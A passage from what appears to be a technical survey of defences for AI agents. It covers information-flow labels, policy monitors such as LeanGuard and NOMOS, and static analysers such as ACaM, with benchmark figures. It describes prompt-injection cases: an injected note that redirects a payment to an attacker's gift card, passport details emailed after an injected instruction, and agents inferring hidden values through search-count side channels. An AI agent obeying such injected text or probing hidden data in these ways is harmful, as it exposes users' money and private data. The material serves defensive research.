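With secret clearance, the Bell-LaPadula agent never obtained the merger plans, so it could not have leaked them even through a channel that FORGE did not monitor. An agent under the toxic-flow policy may have the plans in its prompt, so preventing a leak depends on FORGE monitoring every outgoing channel. The toxic-flow rule also applies only when untrusted input is present, so it would not have stopped the accidental leak of the API key, even if the developer had extended it to uploads. But Bell-LaPadula blocks more harmless work.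 An agent with top-secret clearance cannot email anyone with a lower clearance, even to tell them the time of a meeting.

### More precise rules

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to test how much more work an agent can do if the rules apply to each argument of a call instead of the whole context. Their provenance policy can allow a payment after the agent has read an untrusted page, if the user asked for a payment and the account number came from the user or another trusted source. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the file listing and blocks the deletion of any other.

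They used GPT-4o on AgentDojo to compare this policy with the rules from FIDES. In the three configurations below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With the rules from FIDES | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

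The provenance policy almost doubled the number of completed tasks with little or no loss of security. The agent did not have FIDES's hidden variables, so 33.2% reflects the effect of strict rules on an ordinary agent, not the performance of FIDES as a whole. The remaining attacks under either policy were either calls that FORGE had in fact blocked or recommendations of an attacker's hotel in the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check.

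More precise rules also have more gaps. In three attacked runs without the repeated request, the agent booked a hotel that the attacker specified. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates but with a maximum price, and the policy did not check prices. Someone also has to classify every consequential tool by its effect before the policy can work.

### FlowSeal and a model that judges disclosures

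Some disclosures depend on meaning, which such rules cannot assess. A message may paraphrase a medical record without copying a word of it, or have nothing to do with the record even though the agent has read it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) present FlowSeal, which uses a second model to judge whether a message reveals protected data.

FlowSeal has three levels. Protected records are at the top, the agent's working memory is in the middle once the agent has read such a record, and outside recipients are at the bottom. Software outside the agent's model intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It allows the call if the data's owner has approved the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a blocklist. For all other recipients, it sends the relevant protected records and the proposed message to a separate model, which returns only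 SAFE or BLOCKED.

This judge never receives the conversation, so an attacker cannot persuade it with an invented emergency or a claim of consent. The agent also cannot skip the judge. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient unless the judge wrongly returns SAFE. The proof does not show that the judge's answers are correct.

The attackers in their tests were people who asked the agent for information, not authors of injected instructions. In one attack, they invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, they mixed true and false records and asked the agent to delete the false ones, so that the remaining entries revealed the truth. A third split the request and the disclosure between two channels. The table compares FlowSeal with two prompts from earlier research that tell the agent to check for consent,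 and gives the share of sensitive items that leaked:

| | Simpler consent prompt | Stricter consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false records | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

Across all eight sets of attacks, agents with FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent with another defence and none from one with FlowSeal. A run cost $0.092 without any defence, and FlowSeal added about $0.017. It also increased latency by 37%, much of it because the agent had to rewrite messages that the judge had blocked.

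Two further tests by Shim and colleagues show how much depends on the judge. When they replaced it with a rule that always returned BLOCKED, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, partly because the simulated data owners ignored every request for consent. When the rule always returned SAFE, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of the items.

FlowSeal also withheld data that it should have shared. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, the agent disclosed 32.7% of the requested items with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often. The judge typically errs by missing a secret in a paraphrase or by blocking a harmless message that mentions a protected record by name. Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker might split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. They did not test injected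 instructions, so it is unknown whether text inside a proposed message could mislead the judge.

### Who may lower a label

Strict labels prevent an agent from doing some legitimate work, but letting a model lower them makes security depend on a fallible judgement again. For example, strict labels block a reply telling the builder that the quote is too high, because the reply depends on the secret budget. A model could allow "too high" and block the figure itself, but it might also allow "we could manage a little over forty", which reveals most of the secret.

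Limiting how much information an output reveals may not be enough, because a small amount can be all that an outsider wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about labelled data, and *GIF* (2026) estimates the flow from labelled words in the prompt to the words the model produces. But whether the quote is over budget is a single bit, and in some negotiations the user needs to hide that bit. *GIF* has a model make the final decision to allow or deny, rather than relying on a numerical limit alone.

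Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier has passed it. The integrity label would then depend on a runtime input filter, and any injection the filter missed would count as trusted data. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees.

Other designs let a model tighten the rules but never relax them. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a classifier may veto a call or refer it for further review, but its approval alone cannot permit one. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model identify evidence about a message but not authorise its release, and if two sources give different labels, the system keeps both sets. A mistaken model therefore cannot release anything that the written rules would have blocked. Those rules also block the reply to the builder, and the model cannot override them, so a person or a more precise rule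 still has to permit it.

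## Checking every tool call against written rules

Labels suit rules about where data may go, but organisations also set other rules for agents. For example, a shop may allow an exchange only if the order has arrived and belongs to the customer, and the customer has agreed to pay any difference in price. A policy monitor, a program outside the model, can enforce such rules by checking each tool call before it runs.

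### What a policy monitor relies on

The monitor checks the call's tool name and arguments, the current state of the systems involved, and a record of earlier events. It gets the state and the record from trusted software and ignores claims in the text. If an email says the customer has approved a refund, the monitor still looks for an approval that the harness recorded. An injected instruction can therefore change which call the model requests, but not the facts the monitor uses to check it.

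This protection depends on complete mediation, which means that every call must pass through the monitor. In the CoreBreak flaws, mediation failed because the harness ran calls that had skipped the usual controls.

A monitor also needs a safe way to handle missing information. A fail-closed monitor denies a call whenever it lacks a fact that a rule needs or an error prevents it from applying the rule. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on disputed orders, and the database fails to return an order's dispute status. A fail-closed monitor denies the refund, while a carelessly written one might treat the missing status as no dispute and allow it.

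### Permits, requirements and forbids

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a monitor whose rules are programs in Lean 4, a language for writing both software and machine-checked proofs. LeanGuard has three kinds of rules:

- A permit places a call in a class that the policy allows. Without one, LeanGuard denies the call.
- A requirement adds a condition that the call must also meet, such as the customer's confirmation.
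- A forbid blocks a call whatever permits it has.

If p₁ to pₖ are the permits that apply to a call, r₁ to rₘ the requirements and f₁ to fₙ the forbids, then

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ no error

At least one permit must hold, along with every requirement, and no forbid may hold. The last term makes the evaluation fail-closed.

Many rules depend on earlier events. An agent may have to look up an order before changing it, for instance. LeanGuard expresses such rules with three past-time operators:

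- PREVIOUS p: p held at the preceding relevant event
- ONCE p: p held at some earlier event
- p SINCE q: q held at some earlier event, and p has held continuously since then

A rule can limit these operators to events about one customer, conversation or order, so that looking up one order doesn't allow the agent to change another. It can also set a time limit; in one of the tests, a confirmation expired after ten minutes. All three operators check past events in a single run, so a monitor can enforce these rules.

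### A retail exchange

In the main example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer of an online shop asks an agent to exchange an item for a more expensive one. An injected note in a tool result says the customer has already approved the exchange and tells the agent to charge the price difference to a gift card. The card belongs to the attacker. Without LeanGuard, the agent follows the note and never asks the customer.

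With LeanGuard, the model may still request that call, but the call fails two requirements:

| Condition | First call | Call after the customer confirms |
|---|---|---|
| A permit covers the exchange tool | Yes | Yes |
| The order belongs to the customer | Yes | Yes |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | No | Yes |
| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | No | Yes |
| Decision | Deny | Allow |

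LeanGuard returns the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. The agent asks, the customer confirms on a trusted screen, and LeanGuard allows the new call. The note's claim of approval has no effect because text in a tool result never counts as evidence.

The confirmation can be used only once, for one exact call. LeanGuard records the exchange as under way before the tool runs, so an agent that retries after a failed connection can't reuse the confirmation to make a second exchange.

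### What the Lean proofs cover

A program that applies rules may have bugs. To rule these out, Sankar and colleagues separately defined the meaning of the policy language in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They then proved in Lean that, for every policy and every history, the program's decision matches that definition. So whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the formula above. Lean checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so LeanGuard doesn't have to prove anything while the agent works.

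The guarantee holds only if every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard and the software that reads the shop's database reports its contents accurately. The proofs also don't cover how a conversation becomes a record of consent. In the tests, a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong. One approval, for example, did not preserve the customer's payment limit.

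### Results on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe its main innovation as a telecom domain in which a simulated customer also has tools, such as ones for changing phone settings. The benchmark also covers retail and airline tasks, and each domain has a written policy for the agent. Sankar and colleagues derived 45 rules from the parts of these policies that a tool check can enforce. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them.

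Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, spread over 28 of the 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they executed none, which was guaranteed because LeanGuard runs only calls that pass the same rules. The count of 33 is more informative but probably too low, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether the customer had consented.

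| | No monitor | LeanGuard, denial only | LeanGuard, denial with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a model judged to break the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Giving reasons helped agents recover from a denial. They later met the missing requirement for 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% when LeanGuard gave no reasons. Task completion still fell by 1.8 percentage points overall, which was not statistically significant, but it fell by 7.9 points in retail.

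Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it, without using the model. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded denials that changing the arguments might fix. The search found an allowed call for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the order's original payment method. The agents never received the corrections during the tests, so the effect on task completion is unknown.

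### Results on DTap

The second test used attacks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates more than 50 environments, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and includes both harmless tasks and attacks. Direct attacks come from the user, and indirect attacks come from a third party, who may also tamper with a tool.

Sankar and colleagues tested the same five models in seven of DTap's 14 domains. The agents had permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but no permission to change anything. The table gives success rates without and with LeanGuard:

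| Domain | Harmless tasks | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
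| Files | 22.2% → 3.0% | No tasks | 5.3% → 0.0% |
| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

The read-only permissions explain most of the drop in harmless tasks solved. With LeanGuard, the agents failed 1,918 harmless cases that they had solved without it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard blocked a medical agent from registering the patient, and in another 810 it blocked some other change that the task needed, such as a booking or a trade. Telecom had no such drop because its harmless tasks rarely require the agent to change anything.

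The same permissions also make LeanGuard look more protective than it might be in ordinary use, because an attack that needs a payment cannot succeed if the agent is not allowed to pay anyone. A travel company would have to let its agent make bookings, and the test does not show how many attacks would then succeed. The percentages also exclude runs for which the benchmark gave no verdict, which were 14% of the runs with LeanGuard and 10% of those without it.

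In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool calls that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's answer, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

### Commands with hidden effects

LeanGuard denies any call whose effects it cannot determine. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, and almost half of them were general shell commands, which can run any program. A coding agent would be of little use under this rule.

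*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system. Tether holds the command's network requests and records which files it reads and writes. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether keeps the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a secret inventory into the same file and repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the file's label has changed.

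On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace. It also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The attack result excludes attacks that went through background programs or databases, and attacks that broke no rule about data or access.

### Turning a policy document into rules

Writing the rules by hand is slow, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) introduces a compiler that produces them from a written policy. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary software then repairs or rejects faulty proposals, and the remaining rules check tool calls without a model.

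The checking step matters because a monitor applies a faulty rule exactly as written. A retail policy told the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got anywhere. If T is the set of tools a rule blocks and E the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the compiler replaces T with

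T \ E

which leaves the authentication tools free. Other proposed rules depended on an argument that the tool did not have. When Yu and colleagues switched off all such checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

On τ²-bench, NOMOS reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules. With NOMOS, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without it. That gain could be chance, but the agent became significantly more consistent when it repeated a task two to four times. Retail completion hardly changed.

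They also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, which has no written policies, so they wrote one for each suite. Success rates without and with NOMOS were:

| Suite | Attacks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

Most of these rules check whether the user named the target of an action, such as the recipient of an email. This rarely interferes with legitimate tasks when users name their targets, as they usually do for payments. But Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has to find by reading, such as a link a colleague posted, and the rule treats that link the same as one an attacker planted.

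The rule can also permit an attack. In a travel test with Llama-3.3-70B, the user asked the agent to email a particular address. Following an injected instruction, the agent sent the user's passport and credit card numbers to that address. The policy banned sending such details only to addresses the user had not named, so neither the written clause nor the rule based on it distinguished this email from the one the user had requested. A rule limiting who may read the passport number might have blocked the email, but the policy had none.

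The banking policy had a similar gap. It allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, and in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the injected payment to one of these people instead of the attacker. The benchmark counted all eight as failed attacks, although the user had not asked for the payments.

### A limit set by the data's owner

A monitor can also restrict what a tool returns to the agent. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) call their version out-of-band policy enforcement in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They tested a simplified public release of the system. Their employer, Redpanda Data, has its own production version.

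Two people or teams write the rules. The data's owner sets a ceiling, the most that any agent may do with the data, and a second policy can narrow this for a particular agent. Suppose the owner lets agents list issues in a work-tracking system and see the fields in a set F₁. The agent's own policy restricts it to one team's issues, at most 100 at a time, with the fields in F₂. The agent then receives only that team's issues, no more than 100 of them, with the fields

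F₁ ∩ F₂

Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules does not affect the result, and that an agent's policy can never extend the owner's ceiling. If 𝒯(S) is everything the owner's policy S allows and 𝒯(S, A) is what remains after adding the agent's policy A, then

𝒯(S, A) ⊆ 𝒯(S)

The proofs assume complete mediation and an agent identity that the agent cannot forge, among other conditions. They cover a mathematical model of the system, and the researchers relied on tests to show that the code matches the model. LeanGuard's proofs, by contrast, cover the program that makes the decisions.

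The benchmark had 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted them with no data-handling rules, with six rules in the prompt, and with both the prompt and the monitor:

| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the model's prompt | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
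| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took place | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did the allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Written instructions made the models disclose less protected data in their answers but barely reduced how often that data reached the models. When the researchers gave each group of similar tasks equal weight, the monitor reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points compared with the prompt alone (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The policy was supposed to intervene in 66 of the 71 tasks, so the fall from 79.1% to 60.9% does not show how much ordinary work the monitor would block.

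Hiding a value did not always keep it secret. In four runs, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, an agent searched the hidden email field for fragments such as "yara" and "singh" and learned from the number of matches which fragments the addresses contained. The rules allowed each search, but the counts depended on the secret, a kind of leak that noninterference forbids.

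One of the proofs' conditions also failed to hold in the tests. In 116 runs of the main comparison, the simulated system mishandled a search after the monitor had added its restrictions, and in 65 of those runs it returned more than it should have. Excluding all 116 runs changed the estimated benefit only slightly, to 40.5 points, but the failure shows that a proof can be correct even when the system doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

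### Are the rules the right ones?

The main objection to all these systems is that a proof can show that a monitor enforces its rules, but not that the rules are right. Millstone and colleagues concede that their system "cannot repair a valid but mistaken owner ceiling". Sankar and colleagues warn that their proofs do not catch mistakes in translating the written policy into Lean.

Such mistakes can be hard to notice. The airline policy in τ²-bench prohibits changes to basic economy flights, but elsewhere it allows those passengers to change cabin. The NOMOS rule blocked both kinds of change. The handwritten rules that Yu and colleagues used to check NOMOS contained the same error, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found it by having a second language model review individual refusals and checking those refusals against the policy themselves.

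Replaying old conversations can expose other errors. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues applied the rule to recorded runs in which the agent had succeeded, and it would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. This method finds rules that are too strict, but it won't find a missing rule if nothing in the recordings went wrong.

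Even so, written rules give people something definite to review. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that a monitor replaces an unstable question about how a model will respond to attackers with two engineering questions, whether the policy is right and whether the code is right. In its tests, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded with one model and 12 of 156 with another. All the successful attacks belonged to a single task that the policy permitted, so the developer knew which rule to reconsider.

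*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) finds that general written rules suit agents with a narrow task and few tools, such as an airline agent that must not refund a flight the passenger has already taken. A general assistant would need new rules for each request, which raises the same problem as setting its permissions task by task. *Kairos* (2026) adds that nobody can fully specify a user's intentions in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or deny will either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

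Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, report that their automatically generated rules cover much more of a written policy than earlier handwritten ones. But the policy itself may be incomplete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that instructions rarely specify what counts as sensitive or which websites to trust.

Proofs can test rules against a broader aim. With Tether, a developer can state that an agent must never use the network after reading a sensitive file, and have Lean check that the detailed rules guarantee this. If the rules leave a gap, the proof fails and the developer can look for the missing rule. Someone still has to choose the aim and decide which files are sensitive. If they forget to mark a payroll file as sensitive, the proof will succeed and the agent will be free to upload it.

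## Analysing an agent's code before deployment

A policy monitor enforces rules written in advance, and to write them well, a developer has to know what the agent can do. The developer can learn much of this from the agent's code before deployment. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, has long served this purpose for ordinary software.

### Why ordinary analysers fail on agents

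An ordinary analyser looks for leaks by following function calls and assignments. If one function reads a password and passes it to another that sends it to a website, the analyser can connect the two because the code contains the call between them. In an agent, the model chooses the order of the tools at run time, so the code contains no call between them and the analyser finds no connection.

Agent frameworks also define connections in settings, where an analyser can miss them. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program with two agents that share a memory. One agent can search the web and hand work over to the other, which can send email if a person approves. Text from a web page could therefore end up in an email. The program declares the tools and the permitted handoff as lists of settings, and an analyser that treats these lists as ordinary data misses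 what they allow.

The AgentFlow analyser translates such settings from five frameworks into one graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. The graph includes every step the program permits, regardless of which ones the model chooses. Wang and colleagues identified 238 risks in 5,399 real agent programs where untrusted input could pass through a prompt to a powerful tool.

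### How ACaM traces a leaked token

ACaM, the analyser that derives each tool's capabilities from its code, also models the connections that run through the agent's language model. It relies mainly on static analysis and uses a separate language model for questions about meaning that cannot be answered from the code's structure. Santra and colleagues demonstrate ACaM on the agent whose news tool saves an access token in shared state and whose preferences tool sends that state to a server.

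ACaM first builds a flow graph with two kinds of node, components and conduits. Components are pieces of program logic, such as the agent's control loop, its tools and their helper functions. The model is also represented as a component. Conduits are channels that carry data, such as files, network requests and shared variables. The example has four conduits: the environment variable that contains the token, the shared state, the request to the news service and the request to the preferences server. Edges show which components read from or write to each conduit.

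Each conduit then gets an initial label. Fixed rules label the token's variable SECRET because its name indicates a credential, and label the shared state INTERNAL by default. Both network requests are PUBLIC because an attacker may be able to influence network data. A language model also proposes a label for each conduit, and ACaM keeps the higher one. A wrong label from the model can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot lower the label of a secret that the rules have recognised.

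ACaM tracks exfiltration and injection separately. It follows the token on the exfiltration track and the news service's reply on the injection track, because the reply is untrusted text that the news tool returns to the model. ACaM analyses the news tool before the preferences tool because the news tool writes to the shared state and the preferences tool reads from it. The news tool writes the token there, so ACaM raises the label of the token's entry from INTERNAL to SECRET. It labels each entry separately, so the language setting stored next to the token does not become secret.

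The next stage is a questionnaire for each component. Nineteen of the questions are the same for every agent and include whether the component reads secrets, runs generated code or can leak a secret to an outside destination. A language model adds questions about patterns specific to the agent. In the example, it adds one about whether a secret passes between the two tools through shared state.

Static analysis can answer some questions from the code alone. For example, the news tool reads a variable labelled SECRET, so the tool reads secrets. Other questions depend on what the code is for. A program might branch on the user's role or on the user's language, and the two checks have the same structure, but only the role check controls privileges. ACaM gives such questions to a language model along with the facts from the code, then reruns static analysis so that the model's answers cannot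 override those already established from the code.

If an answer depends on another component, ACaM records a condition:

| Question | Tool | Answer at first | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it read a secret? | News | Yes | Yes |
| Can it leak a secret by itself? | News | No | No |
| Does it take part in a relay? | News | Only if the preferences tool can leak a secret | Yes |
| Does it read a secret? | Preferences | Only if the news tool writes one to the shared state | Yes |
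| Can it leak a secret? | Preferences | Only if the news tool writes one to the shared state | Yes |
| Does it take part in a relay? | Preferences | Only if the news tool writes one to the shared state | Yes |

ACaM resolves these conditions in rounds until a round changes nothing (a fixpoint). The news tool writes a secret to the shared state, so all three answers for the preferences tool become yes. This means the preferences tool can leak a secret, which settles the last open answer for the news tool. The process always ends because a settled answer never changes. Any condition still open at the end becomes "unknown", which ACaM does not treat as safe.

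Finally, ACaM searches the completed graph for nine kinds of dangerous path, without using a language model. In the example it finds this one:

token's variable → news tool → shared state → preferences tool → preferences server

### How accurate the analysis is

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public GitHub repositories, averaging about six tools each. To measure ACaM's accuracy, they took ten of these agents and made 14 altered versions with planted leaks. They then answered the 19 standard questions by hand for all 24 and compared ACaM's answers with their own.

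They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported answers that are right, and recall R, the share of true answers that the method found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ACaM achieved a macro-F1 of 0.983, compared with 0.934 for static analysis alone. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Language models alone scored 0.814, even with the best of 12 combinations of prompt and model chosen for each agent.

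A second test asked each method to reconstruct the planted leaks. The researchers divided a leak into seven facts, including the secret, the tool that starts the leak, the order of the steps and the place where the data leaves. A fact could match fully, partly or not at all:

score = (full matches + ½ × partial matches) / 7

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its best prompt for each agent | 0.903 |
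| Claude Opus 4.8 with its best prompt for each agent | 0.888 |
| Pysa, a conventional analyser from Meta | 0.342 |
| Semgrep, a conventional analyser that matches code patterns | 0.265 |
| Pysa with a rule that whatever enters the model may come out | 0.225 |

Pysa's results show where conventional analysis fails. Pysa scored 0.929 on each of the three altered agents whose only planted leak was a web request inside a tool, but zero on both agents whose planted leaks included a route through shared state or a separate process. Adding a crude rule for the model lowered Pysa's average score because the rule introduced connections that the analysis could not resolve.

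ACaM's lead over the language models is much smaller, at 0.077 on a seven-fact score, or about half a fact per leak. The models usually identified the secret and the exit correctly but left out steps in between. They failed to match the full order of steps in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. Both models are older than Anthropic's current ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

The researchers also designed the planted leaks themselves, and all are of kinds that ACaM was built to trace. A high score shows that the method works on such leaks, but real developers and attackers may produce other kinds.

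### What ACaM found in real agents

Santra and colleagues then ran ACaM on all 43 agents without planting anything. The table counts distinct paths, each with its own combination of source and sink:

| Kind of path | Paths | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 107 | The researchers, by hand |
| Exposure of secrets | 16 | The researchers, by hand |
| Indirect prompt injection | 1,692 | A verification agent |
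| SQL injection | 64 | A verification agent |
| Missing access control | 15 | A verification agent |
| Other | 26 | A verification agent |

The 123 paths in the top two rows are the best supported, because the researchers checked that each one exists in the code, though they did not exploit them all. Only a language model checked the other 1,797 paths, receiving one at a time with its source code. This verification agent accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium-severity ones. Those rates could mean that ACaM's search is precise or that the verification agent accepts paths it should reject. The researchers did not check a random sample by hand to find out which.

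The 1,692 paths for indirect prompt injection measure how often these agents are exposed to untrusted text. Any agent that reads the web has this exposure, which is not an architectural flaw on its own.

The researchers built working exploits for ten findings in nine agents and reported them to the maintainers. Six of the findings allowed code execution. The others were an indirect prompt injection, shared-state poisoning, an access control failure and a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which a web page runs code that an attacker has saved in it. Three of the ten required the attacker to already be able to write files on the agent's machine or a shared volume. The researchers tried no model stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5.

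Six of the ten confirmed exploits also relied on questions that a language model had added for the particular agent. Nobody has measured ACaM's accuracy on these added questions. The macro-F1 of 0.983 covers only the 19 standard questions, because the researchers had no fixed standard for judging the others.

### False alarms and missed flaws in ACaM

ACaM assumes the worst case, that any tool the model can call may receive tainted data from the prompt. It also ignores sanitisers, functions that remove dangerous content from data, because whether data is safe depends on where it goes next. Both choices can cause false alarms. In the tests, the largest group of false alarms came from agents that read their own internal files, which outsiders normally cannot write to. ACaM flagged these reads as possible injections. If a developer puts the files on a shared volume, the same finding may become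 correct without any change to the code.

Other choices can make ACaM miss flaws. If a program builds a file's name while running, ACaM cannot tell which file it will read, so it labels the contents INTERNAL. Some of these files may contain secrets, but labelling them all SECRET would produce too many false alarms. ACaM also cannot order two tools that each read what the other writes, so it leaves them out of its ordering of components. None of the 43 agents had such a loop.

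ACaM analyses only Python and does not cover self-modifying or deliberately obfuscated code. An average run took 57 seconds and cost $0.77 in model use. Over 15 repeated runs, only 0.5% to 2% of the answers changed between runs.

### Configuration files and credentials

Some permissions are set in configuration files rather than in the agent's Python code. For instance, a file that connects an agent to an MCP server may give the server access to a whole disk or contain a password. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an analyser that reads nine formats of MCP configuration as well as Python code. It also looks for credentials, such as keys left in files, and for excessive system privileges.

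They tested it on a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws:

| Analyser | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit, an analyser for Python | 11 | 26 | 0 |

Bandit's counts add up to only 37 flaws rather than 42, so its result is not directly comparable. Agent Audit's developers also built the benchmark, and ten of the 42 flaws concern MCP configuration, which the other two analysers don't interpret. The result is good evidence that agents' configuration needs checking, but weaker evidence of how Agent Audit would perform on other people's agents.

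Agent Audit tracks data only within a single function, so it could not follow the token from the news tool to the preferences tool. It also handles sanitisers in the opposite way to ACaM. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90. If the code contains a recognised safety check, such as one that tests a value's type, Agent Audit multiplies the confidence by 0.20:

0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

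It suppresses anything scoring below 0.30, so this finding would disappear unless another rule raised its score. That prevents a false alarm if the check is adequate, but hides the flaw if it isn't. A check that tests only the input's type, for example, can still let through text that is a dangerous command.

### The context of a sensitive operation

An operation that can run commands or delete files is not necessarily a flaw. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives three short tools that contain the same command-running operation. One passes the agent's input straight into the command. Another first replaces the input with a fixed value, so the agent cannot influence the command. The last checks the input against a list of allowed values. A search for the operation alone would report all three as the same problem.

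Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, starts from each sensitive operation and works backwards through the nearby code. It records where the operation's input comes from, whether that source is less trusted, and whether the code contains a possible guard, such as a list of allowed values, a login check or a sandbox. It doesn't determine whether the operation is a vulnerability.

AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 public repositories in about 51 minutes. Reviewing them by hand at one minute each would take almost 400 hours. The tool found evidence that agent-related input could influence 41.15% of the operations, and it found a possible guard for 12.88%. These percentages partly reflect what the tool can detect. For example, it found no evidence about privileges for any operation, although real agents run with privileges.

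Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of guards or the conditions of use. These cases show that a raw count of sensitive operations could greatly overstate the number of vulnerabilities, but they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the share of warnings that are false.

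In a test on nine further cases, AgentSecGraph's records preserved 91.1% of the relevant context, compared with 40.0% for a simpler graph and 20.0% for a record of the operation alone. The two simpler records leave out guards by design, so they could not have shown any of the five known guards. The 91.1% measures retained context, not how many flaws were found.

### Whether a weakness is reachable

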